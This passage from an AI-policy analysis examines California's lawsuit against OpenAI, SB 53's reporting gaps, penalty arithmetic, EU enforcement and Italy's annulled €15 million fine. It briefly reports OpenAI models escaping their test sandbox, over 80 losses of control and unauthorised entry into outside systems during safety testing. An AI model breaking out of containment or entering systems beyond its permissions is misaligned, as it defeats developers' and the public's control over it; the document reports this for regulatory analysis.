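This reply has some support. In October, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Punto Informatico. But failures at other companies do not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own safeguards. No court has ruled on either claim.

### Why California did not rely on its AI law

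SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but only those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The state said the attack did not reach the reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that it was still strong. By September he was saying that Governor Gavin Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing an earlier, broader bill.

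The reporting threshold is only part of the explanation, because the complaint also alleges failures that resemble breaches of SB 53's other duties, which require developers to follow their own safety frameworks and not mislead people about compliance. Fortune wrote in February that the Midas Project's allegations over GPT-5.3-Codex might become the law's first test, but no public action under SB 53 appears to have followed.

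The choice of remedies may have mattered more. SB 53 lets the state seek a fine for these breaches, but Bonta also wants OpenAI to change how it tests models, which a court can order under the older laws. The penalties under those laws are also much harder to predict. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, less than SB 53 allows for one violation. But California courts can count each deceptive communication separately. Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation, under the Unfair Competition Law and a related false advertising law. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million users and counted each as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

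This uncertainty helps deter breaches. A developer that had treated SB 53's $1 million penalty as the price of a breach now knows that the state can also seek its profits and a court order.

The same uncertainty makes the law harder to follow. A developer cannot calculate its likely penalty, and it may not know how secure a test environment must be until a judge has weighed the danger of the tests against their social value. Developers may also become less willing to disclose incidents. OpenAI itself disclosed the figure of 80, and a competitor that has kept quiet might conclude that it was wise. A published penalty reduction for prompt and complete reports would help, though OpenAI might not qualify for it if the allegations of obstruction are true.

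Other authorities have turned to older laws. Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In January the European Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act over sexualised images made with its Grok tool, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

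The AI Act's ban on systems that create such images without consent took effect on 2 December. That day the Commission again used the Digital Services Act, to question Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*. There are ordinary reasons for using that law both times. The AI Act's ban did not exist in January, and the December questions concerned app stores and platforms that distribute other companies' products.

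Authorities choose the law that gives them the best chance of success, so one suit does not prove that SB 53 is useless, but it does suggest two changes to the law. Lawmakers could make any unauthorised entry into an outside system a reportable incident, even during a safety test. They could also add a remedy that a group of US states has already demanded in a letter to OpenAI, requiring a developer to stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it shows that it can test in a controlled and responsible way. Developers would then know about the remedy before the next test, and the state would not have to rely on the broad idea of a public nuisance.

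### Italy's €15 million fine

An older case shows how much can change on appeal. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million under the GDPR. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not been open enough with users, and had no adequate age checks. The authority also ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the relevant period.

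A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. The authority had imposed the fine about 21 months after starting its investigation, and the court case took another 15 months. Unless a higher court restores the fine, the authority will collect nothing.

Annulling a fine weakens deterrence almost as much as failing to discover the breach, although the company still has to pay its lawyers and live with the publicity. One Italian case cannot show how often courts will annul fines on AI developers, and it was decided under a different law from the AI Act.

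### Which measures have data

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Measure | EU rules for general-purpose models | California's suit | Italy's fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches found | No formal findings, but questions to more than 30 companies about missing summaries | No court findings, but more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported | Several, in a decision that the court annulled |
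| Time to decision | No decision after four months of enforcement | No ruling yet | About 21 months to the fine and 15 more to the annulment |
| Fine compared with gain | No data | No data | OpenAI compared the fine with its revenue, but its gain is unknown |
| Money collected after appeal | No data | No data | None, unless a higher court restores the fine |
| Repeat breaches | No data | No data | No data |

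Without waiting for a fine, the Commission could publish how many of the 30 or so companies have released a training-data summary since August. If most have, a formal request may be enough to enforce simple duties. If few have, the Commission could show that it will use its power to fine by acting on these similar and easily proved breaches.
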